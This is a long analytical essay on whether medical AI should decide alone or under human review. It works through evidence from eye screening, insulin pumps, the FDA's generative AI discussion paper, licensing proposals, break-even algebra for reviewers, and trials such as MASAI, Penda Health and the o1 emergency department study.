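Eye screening suits autonomous AI because the task is narrow, and people can measure the results and usually have time to correct mistakes. The software answers one question from one kind of image, and expert readers can grade the same eyes to count its errors. A specialist sees every patient the software refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry. A missed case is more serious, but retinopathy usually develops slowly and another screening is due in a year. Renewing a stable patient's prescription, as in Utah, has some of the same features, though a wrong drug can do harm within days.

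Software that looks for only one disease can also miss signs of others. In the pivotal trial, it sent home six patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration, which an eye doctor might have noticed. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* observes that removing the clinician also ends the steady supply of corrections that could improve the system. To find out how many cases the software misses, a clinic has to pay someone to examine a sample of the patients the software cleared.

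A system for open-ended care would have to get reliable facts from patients who don't know which facts matter, and good results on prepared cases don't show that it can. Even the eye software, which needs only photographs, had a sensitivity of 87% in the clinic, compared with 97% for an almost identical version in a laboratory study, partly because the clinic trial used a stricter standard. A system for open-ended care would also have to recognise cases it can't handle. The eye system gave no answer for 4% of patients and the urgent care system gave none for 21%, so a service built on the urgent care system would still need physicians for about a fifth of its visits.

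Measurement is harder too. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji takes medicine's decades of work on quality improvement as a reason for caution, and starts from a standard framework that separates the structure, process and outcomes of care. A correct diagnosis is part of the process, but patients care about the outcome, which also depends on whether they take the drug and come back for the test. The eye trial compared the software with expert readers and did not count how many people kept their sight. This matters less for retinopathy, because doctors already know that early treatment prevents blindness. For an 80-year-old with five illnesses, there may be no agreed right answer to grade the software against, so researchers would have to compare the outcomes of patients treated with and without a physician.

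Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite the driverless car, which handles an open-ended task. They say that human drivers with automatic safety features still kill 70% more people than Waymo's cars would. This is a fair answer to people who would trust machines only with narrow tasks. The same comparison is harder to make in medicine, because crashes are easy to count, while Emanuel concedes that nobody knows exactly how often doctors miss a diagnosis.

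Mistakes in open-ended care can also be impossible to undo. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a study of 76 real emergency cases in which OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, reached an exact or very close diagnosis 67% of the time, against 55% and 50% for two attending physicians. Newer models may well do better, but o1-preview was still wrong in a third of the cases, and some of those patients could not wait even a day for someone to notice the mistake.

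## The case for experts who supervise systems, not single cases

When an AI system decides alone, people still have to choose it, test it, limit what it may do and watch its results. Some scholars of law and medicine want experts to put most of their effort into this work. They think physicians who approve AI outputs one at a time often do so as a formality, and that this approval protects patients less than regulators assume.

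In the dispute over flecainide in Utah, for example, removing the drug from the software's list would stop every renewal of it at once, while physicians reviewing renewals one at a time would have to reach the same conclusion for each patient.

### Why approval becomes a formality

The legal scholar Nicholson Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, describes three levels at which people can govern medical AI. National bodies such as the FDA can review a product before hospitals buy it, and each hospital can test it again in its own conditions. Much of the remaining work falls to the clinician who uses it, and Price argues that a growing body of research shows clinicians are poorly prepared for this work.

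Clinicians are supposed to catch medical AI's errors, adjust its advice to the situation and notice bias, but Price argues in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) that many know little about how AI goes wrong and have no time to find out. He expects medical schools to close some of this knowledge gap, but thinks automation bias and rushed working conditions will remain. For now, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians limited, clearly defined checking duties, with training and support. In the long term, he wants developers to test how AI performs with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use.

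This would change what a developer has to prove. A trial with attentive specialists at a teaching hospital measures the software and the specialists together, so it is poor evidence about a rural clinic that has the same software and no specialist. A trial of the software alone would be more useful to the clinic because it would measure how the software performs when nobody corrects it.

Local testing would still matter. Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospital where its developers built it, but failed at other hospitals because it had learned features of the original building and equipment. A radiologist elsewhere might notice some wrong answers without seeing what they had in common. A hospital that first tested the software on its own old X-rays could find the problem before it affected anyone. But many small or poorly funded hospitals lack the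 staff for such tests, so they rely on their clinicians instead.

A clinician who suspects that an AI tool is wrong may still accept its result, because overriding it can mean more work and more legal risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If the specialist accepts the tool's result, the patient may have a biopsy she doesn't need. If the specialist overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient, and risk being liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

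*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, Lancet, 2026) adds two problems that a diligent reviewer would not solve. AI can repeat existing inequalities in care on a very large scale, and a single reviewer may not notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The paper also points out that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that constant human review is unrealistic and might add risk.

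These papers agree more about the problem than about the remedy. Price looks forward to AI that works without constant clinician oversight. Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI output to be one contribution to a discussion among clinicians. They also want community bodies that can suspend a harmful system, and more of the liability to fall on the organisations that design and deploy it. A reader can therefore accept that routine approval is weak without accepting that physicians should leave individual cases to AI.

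### Four conditions for real oversight

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen tried to specify what a reviewer needs in order to protect patients. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, which announced their commentary in npj Digital Medicine, there are four conditions:

- knowledge of the system
- time to assess its outputs
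- authority to challenge its recommendations
- practical ability to intervene

A physician who reviews prescription renewals after software has sent them may have full authority to reverse them. But if she has two minutes per case and doesn't know that the software lacks recent kidney test results, she will rarely find a reason to reverse one. When she does, the patient may already have taken the drug.

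Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, use the four conditions to compare a particular checking duty with the reviewer's abilities. A single serious deficit can make the check ineffective, and the same reviewer may be well equipped for one task and poorly equipped for another. Their framework also implies that explanations of the AI's output or links to sources help only a reviewer who has time to read them and authority to act.

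Their own evidence is thin, because they analysed 64 Reddit threads, mostly from nursing forums, and did not observe a hospital using AI. Some contributors said that AI drafted notes faster but that they still had to check them against the sources. In two threads, people predicted that managers would fill the time saved with more work while the notes still needed checking. A hospital could plausibly lose the second condition this way, but a study of working clinicians would be needed to show how often it happens.

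The EU's AI Act already requires some of this for high-risk AI. According to Atiku and colleagues' summary of Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and be able to override or stop it. Those duties resemble three of the four conditions, but they don't by themselves give a reviewer more time per patient.

Some of the conditions are easier to meet when experts supervise systems instead of single cases. A pharmacist who spends two days a month studying a few hundred prescription renewals, with their full records, has time to learn how the software fails and can be given the authority to change its rules. But she can no longer intervene for most of the patients she reads about. This is worthwhile if changing the rules prevents more harm than stopping individual prescriptions would have.

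### An error that no single case shows

The strongest reason to study systems is that some errors can't be seen in any one patient's record. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found such an error in commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the risk score it gave each patient predicted how much their care would cost.

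Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. The first sees specialists often, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The second has trouble getting appointments, and her care costs $7,000. Software that forecasts both costs perfectly will give the first woman a higher score, although they are equally sick. In the United States, health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs because access to care was unequal, so the software tended to score Black patients too low.

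A physician who checked the second woman's score would have found few visits and low costs in her record, which would have seemed to confirm the score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment. A physician who knew her well might still have thought the score was wrong, but could not have told from one case whether the error was due to chance or bias. The staff of the extra-help programme might never have seen her file, because her low score kept her off their list.

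To find the bias, someone had to compare many patients of different races with the same score and measure their illness by something other than cost. Obermeyer and colleagues did this and found that, at a given score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

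This was a correlated error, because the same choice of target shaped the scores in every health system that used the software. The researchers also addressed it at the level of the system, by later developing a fairer and more accurate version. Their measurements came from one academic medical centre, so the effect may have been larger or smaller elsewhere.

The case reflects less well on how hospitals supervised their systems in practice. The software already affected millions of patients when academic researchers published the result, which they found because they thought to compare patients by race. A hospital that buys AI often lacks the information to make this comparison in advance. According to The Regulatory Review, Price notes that fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data. Freeing experts from case review would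 have exposed the bias only if someone had then given them the data and the job of looking for it.

### Automated insulin delivery as a precedent

Patients with type 1 diabetes already use machines that make treatment decisions without a clinician approving each one. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose, typically every five minutes, a program calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump delivers it. In 2016, the FDA approved the first such system that could both increase and decrease insulin. Most of these systems are hybrids, so the patient still has to tell the device about meals.

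The clinician's work comes before and after the dosing. She helps to choose the device and teaches the patient to use it. Depending on the model, she sets the glucose target and values such as the insulin needed for a given amount of carbohydrate. At a later appointment she checks the record for patterns, such as low glucose at three every night, and changes the settings. A device that can adjust the dose every five minutes makes up to 288 decisions a day, or about 26,000 between appointments three months apart. Nobody could approve them one at a time, and a dose held for approval would often come too late.

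Too much insulin can kill. Automated dosing works despite this risk because the sensor measures the result of each dose soon afterwards, and the device can reduce or stop the next one. The program also limits how much insulin the pump can deliver, and an alarm sounds if glucose falls too low. If the sensor fails, the pump can usually go back to a preset rate. The patient wears the device, can switch it off, and knows how to treat low glucose with sugar. The patient is what this debate calls the human on the loop, and the clinician supervises the system.

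Much of medicine lacks this feedback. Software that renews lisinopril cannot continuously monitor the patient's kidneys, and weeks may pass before a blood test shows damage. Insulin dosing also has a clear numerical target, while a good decision about cancer screening depends on what the patient wants. The insulin precedent supports autonomous decisions where someone can measure the result quickly and correct it. Supervisors of other systems have to create that feedback, for example by requiring a kidney test before the third renewal.

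### Licensing AI like a clinician

For AI that handles many kinds of problem, supervisors also need a way to decide which systems may practise. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in JAMA in May 2026, proposes that governments license autonomous AI much as they license clinicians. Wachter and Emanuel, who disagree about how good AI will be without a physician, wrote it with Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania. According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, the three think licensing matters most for AI that sets its own goals, plans the steps and carries them out unsupervised.

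Eric Bressman, also at Pennsylvania, and his coauthors made a similar proposal in 2025. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes their idea for a federal digital licensing board. It can be unclear who is accountable for a medical AI product when one company builds the underlying model, another adapts it for medicine and others add tools. Under a licence, the product itself would have to meet standards of practice and undergo continuing surveillance.

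Regulators usually approve a medical device for a stated use. This works for software that answers one question about a photograph of the retina, but it works less well for a general medical assistant, because nobody can list every question patients will ask. Licensing boards likewise can't test new doctors on every possible case, so they rely on examinations, supervised practice and later reassessment. Utah's phased schedules already resemble supervised practice.

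The analogy with licensing doctors has limits. A person who passes a hard medical exam usually also has ordinary abilities that the exam didn't test, such as noticing that a patient is confused, and an AI system might not. A mistaken licence would also do more damage, because the software could affect many more patients than one doctor. And a company can change its software overnight, so a licence would have to cover a particular version or require new tests after each substantial change.

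### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA outlined a related approach within medical device law in a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the FDA, the approach includes a risk assessment on two axes, testing before release that draws on how physicians train and qualify, and monitoring after release.

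The first axis is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it provides information without recommending anything specific. At the next, its information directs someone to act. Above that, the software itself acts, first under a clinician's supervision and then fully autonomously. The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports several of the agency's examples, three of which are below.

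| Function | How independently it acts | Harm if it is wrong | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a person with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department | Directs a person to act | Severe | High, although it only gives information |
| Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Less severe than for stroke | Below the stroke example |
| Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Severe | Near the top |

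A company can't lower its software's place on the grid by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. On this grid, Doctronic's renewals would move towards full autonomy as Utah's physicians stopped approving each renewal.

Testing would begin with benchmarking, in which the developer runs the finished product through many prepared cases. Innolitics lists ten elements, including whether the product recognises an emergency, calculates doses correctly, gives the same answer to a reworded question, and works equally well for people with different accents. A product that sent everyone to the emergency department would also fail. The graders, whether people or an AI model, would have to be independent of the developer.

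Clinical confirmation would follow, because a product that does well on prepared cases may do badly with real patients. The FDA describes five methods. The least demanding is to run the software on old patient records. Another is *shadow deployment*, in which the software processes current cases but clinicians don't see its answers. Developers could also use actors who play patients, ask clinicians to judge the software's work on real cases, or run a prospective study, which follows patients from the start. Riskier functions would need stronger evidence.

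After release, a developer might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and look for *drift*, a gradual change in performance. The agency asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before release. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies that would save money under this approach, strongly favours it. It reasonably argues that a study before release tests only one version on one group of patients. But monitoring detects many errors only after patients have been exposed to them. That may be tolerable for a strep prescription that a clinic can correct the next day, but clot-dissolving treatment can cause fatal bleeding within hours.

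The people who monitor a system also need to look beyond its outputs. *From model failure to system harm* gives the example of software that finds more cases of a disease but refers so many patients to specialists that waiting times grow. The paper recommends tracking waiting times, treatment and patient outcomes, and deciding in advance what will trigger a response, such as going back to the earlier arrangement.

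The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in how it regulates such devices. The agency set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for comments but has not committed to a next step. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, warns that formal policy may take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices more generally in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Covington also notes that the FDA's new paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that the ideas for monitoring may need new legal authority.

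### The patient whom the average hides

The main objection to supervising systems is that a good overall result can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose software handles 10,000 prescription renewals a month and makes mistakes in 200 of them, or 2%. If its error rate is instead 40% for 50 patients with a rare kidney disease, the total rises only to about 219, or 2.2%, which a supervisor could easily take for ordinary variation. A physician who looked at one of those 50 patients might have seen the danger at once.

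Supervisors can answer part of this by reporting results separately for different groups, but they have to know which groups to examine, and 50 patients may be too few for a reliable monthly figure. They can also make the software escalate unusual cases. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes such a design for prostate scans, in which the software rules out disease only when its confidence is high and uncertain scans go to manual review. Staff can also send any case to a radiologist if the image is poor or the result looks wrong. This protects patients whose cases the software or staff flag as difficult, but not those for whom the software is confidently wrong and nobody questions the result.

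Patients could notice some of those errors. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, proposes that patients should have a right to know what AI does in their care, to contest its recommendations, and to reach a person who can change the decision. These rights would help a patient when software refuses to renew a drug she has taken safely for years, but they would have done little for the second woman in the cost example, who had no reason to suspect that her score was too low. Yu also recognises that people with poor digital skills or limited access may be least able to use these rights, although they could benefit most.

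Defenders of system supervision can also reply that a physician who approves each case misses individual patients too, for the reasons Price and Toro-Tobon give. This reply is strong where approval takes a few seconds and the physician sees only what the software shows, but weaker where the physician examines the patient independently and has time to disagree. Yu would base the level of protection partly on how urgent a decision is and whether it is reversible. By that standard, a clinic could leave routine eye screening to a supervised system and still require a physician to approve clot-dissolving treatment, if the physician can do so quickly enough and meets the other conditions for real oversight.

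## Whether a human reviewer makes the machine's decisions better or worse

Physicians who check an AI's decisions improve them only if the errors they correct outweigh those they introduce. Simple algebra shows what Emanuel and the AMA would each have to demonstrate.

### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right by itself. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right answers. After review, the correct decisions are the right answers that the reviewer left alone, a(1 − f), plus the errors that the reviewer corrected, (1 − a)d. Accuracy is therefore:

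a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Review helps if this is greater than *a*, which requires (1 − a)d to be greater than af. Solving for *a* gives the condition:

a < d / (d + f)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its right answers. The reviewer then improves overall accuracy only if the AI alone is right less than about 93% of the time (0.40 / 0.43).

| AI alone | Right answers left alone | Errors corrected | Accuracy after review |
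|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 82.5% | 6.0% | 88.5% |
| 95% | 92.2% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 0.4% | 96.4% |

The reviewer is equally careful in all three rows. In 1,000 cases, the weakest AI makes 150 errors. The reviewer corrects 60 of them but changes about 26 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves about 116 errors. The strongest AI makes only 10 errors. The reviewer corrects 4 of them but changes about 30 right answers to wrong ones, which raises the total to about 36.

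The threshold depends only on the ratio of *d* to *f*. To improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the ratio must be more than 99. The reviewer in the table has a ratio of about 13.

A physician who ignores the AI faces the same problem. Suppose she decides every yes-or-no case without looking at the AI's answer, and is right 90% of the time whether or not the AI is right. Then *d* is 90%, *f* is 10%, and the threshold is 90%, so replacing the AI's decisions with hers helps only if she is more accurate than the AI. A physician who is less accurate than the AI can still improve its decisions, but only if she leaves most of them alone and chooses well which to change.

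In practice *d* and *f* can change. A better AI may stop making obvious errors, and the remaining ones may be harder to catch. A reviewer who has come to trust the system may override it less often, which lowers both numbers. A hospital that measures them for one version of the software therefore can't assume they will be the same for the next.

### When some errors do more harm than others

The rule so far counts every error equally. Let *H* be the average harm that the reviewer prevents by correcting an error, and *K* the average harm of a wrong override. Review then reduces total harm if:

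a < dH / (dH + fK)

A reviewer who lowers accuracy can still reduce harm if the errors corrected are worse than the errors introduced. The reviewer of the 99% accurate AI corrects 4 errors and introduces about 30. Suppose the AI is renewing prescriptions, each corrected error would have put a patient in hospital, and each wrong override delays a harmless renewal by a day. If a hospital stay is ten times as bad as a delay, review prevents 40 units of harm and causes about 30, so patients are better off even though accuracy falls from 99% to 96.4%. Review breaks even when a hospital stay is about 7.4 times as bad as a delay.

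Review can also do more harm than good even when it reduces the number of errors. With the 85%-accurate AI, the reviewer corrects 60 errors and introduces about 26. But if the AI's errors are mostly missed minor conditions and the reviewer's wrong overrides lead to unnecessary operations, each wrong override might do three times as much harm as a corrected error prevents. If each correction prevents one unit of harm, review would then prevent 60 units and cause about 77.

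Reviewers may also be better at catching some errors than others. Most physicians would reject ivermectin as a treatment for testicular cancer, but few could spot a slightly wrong dose in a queue of several hundred. The average *d* understates the value of review if the dangerous errors are obvious, and overstates it if they look plausible. A study that reports only overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases.

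### What 106 experiments found

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a May 2026 article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, describes a long-held expectation in medical computing, the "fundamental theorem of informatics", that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this expectation against 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined.

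The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy and quality, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The human-AI combination did clearly better than the person alone (+0.64), but slightly worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.23).

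Two tasks from a single study show that the two results are compatible. In both tasks, people saw an item and the AI's prediction, then made the final decision.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people working with the AI were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. A company that could let the AI decide would therefore do better without human review, but one that had to keep people in charge, perhaps because the law required it, would do much better if they used the AI. Critics of human review usually have in mind a choice between the AI alone and the AI with a reviewer, but many hospitals currently have to keep people in charge and can only choose whether to give them AI.

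The bird task went differently because people were better at it than the AI when each worked alone. Across the experiments, human-AI combinations gained (+0.46) when people outperformed the AI and lost (−0.54) when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which means a higher ratio of *d* to *f* in the break-even rule. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

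The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did somewhat better (+0.19). That gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The researchers' explanation is that creative work often mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in, so each can do what it is good at. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

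These results are averages over experiments that varied a great deal. Some participants were doctors, while others were students or people recruited online, and most of the AI systems were older than today's language models. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly harsh, because the higher scorer in a small experiment is partly lucky, and a hospital has to choose between the physician and the AI before it knows which would score higher.

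*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later review limited to medicine, analysed 52 studies and likewise found that AI helps clinicians but that the pair rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgement first. This may be because clinicians who saw the AI's answer at the start deferred to it more, which would help if the AI was usually more accurate than they were but would do harm with a poor AI.

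### Trials with language models and written cases

Most of these studies used older AI systems, so trials with language models are a better guide to current practice. In one randomised trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, barely more than the 74% scored by physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

That trial's researchers suggested that the physicians lacked practice in prompting the model. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested a remedy in 2026. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and criticise both. Seventy physicians took part, mostly in internal medicine. The researchers assigned 27 to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to answer first and then revise their answers.

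| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The differences among the last three rows were too small to be statistically reliable, except that seeing the AI first had a somewhat larger advantage when the researchers scored only the final diagnosis and next steps. With a better-designed system, the physicians no longer made the AI's decisions much worse, but they did not improve them. The 75% comes from the 43 physicians' first answers, before they saw the AI's analysis, so some of their improvement may come from looking at the case twice.

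Everett and colleagues also reported changes in both directions. After physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Most of the drops were a single point, but the researchers did not estimate how many would have harmed a patient.

The pattern was different for treatment decisions. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomly assigned 92 physicians to answer questions about five written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 41% with GPT-4 and 34% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 42%, so physicians who used it did about as well as the model by itself. The effect of a human reviewer can therefore differ between tasks even when the AI is the same.

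Other results with language models are also mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, combined trials and found that clinicians using the models did not consistently outperform the AI alone. They called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

### OpenAI's o1 in a Boston emergency department

The best-known comparison of a reasoning model with physicians is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026). It used 76 real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians listed possible diagnoses at three points in each case, using only the records available at the time. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and could rarely tell. The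 table below shows how often the lists from o1 and from each physician contained the exact diagnosis or one very close.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available, and was statistically significant only at the first two stages. This may be because a model can list many causes of a vague complaint, while a physician with test results needs less help.

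The researchers also tested an earlier version, o1-preview, on several sets of written cases. It listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. On the five treatment cases from the GPT-4 trial, it scored 89%, compared with 41% for the physicians who had used GPT-4. Those physicians never worked with o1-preview on these cases, so nobody knows how they would have done with it.

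The model had no clear advantage in identifying "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones that are most dangerous to overlook. Its lists included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians. An AI can therefore be more accurate on average without being safer in the cases where an error is worst. Peter Brodeur, one of the study's lead authors, warned in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might name the right diagnosis and also recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

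The study does not measure *d* or *f*, because no physician reviewed o1's answers. It shows that o1 was more accurate than two physicians at one part of emergency care. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI is more accurate than the humans, the two together usually do worse than the AI alone. It is plausible that these two physicians would have made o1's lists worse, but nobody tested this.

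### Are the cases too clean?

Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, is sceptical of results from simulated patients. In one study with patient actors and 150 case scenarios, AI outperformed specialists on 30 of 32 measures. Topol warns in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026) that the study is "not representative of the real world of medical practice", and he thinks language models are not ready for broad medical use. He does, however, cite a randomised trial in medical centres on four continents as confirmation of AI's benefits in eye care.

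His objection applies to much of the literature. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half of the studies used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real patient data.

The Science study answers part of this objection, because its emergency cases came from unedited hospital records rather than tidy summaries. Adam Rodman, a senior author, told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". But clinicians had already talked to the patients and chosen what to write down, so the model still depended on their work. It also couldn't see that a patient looked grey or hear that he was short of breath.

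Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model gave a second opinion on the diagnosis and did not make decisions in real time or manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues largely agree. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, point out that emergency physicians often have to decide where a patient should go and what to do immediately, and ask for trials in actual care.

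Ranji's distinction between the process and the outcome of care would matter even if the cases were perfectly realistic. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, supports his concern about what researchers measure. Most of the studies reported benefits from combining people and AI, but they usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of what happened to patients. Emanuel answers that missing rules on approval, liability and payment delay studies in real care. That explains the gap in the evidence, but it doesn't show whether combining people and AI helps patients.

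### What happened with real patients

The study of 461 virtual urgent care visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite nearly measures both sides of the break-even rule. According to Sensible Medicine, the AI's recommendation and the physician's final decision differed in some way in 199 visits. In 111 of these, the graders thought at least one of the recommendations was inadequate or potentially harmful. The physician's was worse in 71 cases and the AI's in 40. If the physicians had read the AI's advice and deliberately overruled it in all 111, they would have improved 40 decisions and made 71 worse.

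But some physicians may not have read the advice, and the unblinded graders included employees of the company that made the AI. The figures also leave out the visits for which the AI made no recommendation, where a physician probably helps most.

#### Mammograms in Sweden

The strongest evidence from actual patient care comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system scored each scan for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the scans with high scores, and one read the others. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Sánchez brings together the trial's three analyses, the largest covering 105,934 women.

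| Per 1,000 women screened, unless stated | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If workload means the number of individual readings, only about 12% of scans in the AI group had a second reader.

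Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, are the usual measure of what screening misses, though some of them develop after the last screening. Their rate was slightly lower with AI, which could be due to chance. The trial met its preset standard for showing that the AI-supported procedure was no worse on this measure, even though halving the reading of most scans could easily have led to more missed cancers. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or relatively large (38 against 48).

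The AI-supported procedure found about 140 more cancers per 100,000 women at screening, but only about 21 fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Some may never have caused symptoms, so treating them would have been unnecessary. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so its results don't show how many cancers belong to each group.

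MASAI is good evidence that AI can safely reduce the number of radiologists who read each scan. It does not show that the remaining radiologist is unnecessary, because a person read every mammogram. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of assigning readers by risk from the benefit of marking suspicious areas.

#### Primary care in Kenya

In the Kenyan studies, the AI reviewed the human instead. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients without a doctor. As an officer types notes, a system called AI Consult checks them with OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal, which the officer can ignore. The same break-even rule applies, so the AI improves decisions only if it corrects more of the officer's errors than it introduces through bad advice.

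*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits at Penda, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Topol cites it as evidence that AI can help patients outside rich countries.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then measured patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering from a harmful mistake such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

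The raw percentages are slightly misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the group without AI, while another supplied 90 and 585. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Ranji cites the trial as a case in which AI improved the process and did not affect the outcome. The process did improve, since expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better. But the claim that AI did not affect the outcome is a little too strong, because the researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures and it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

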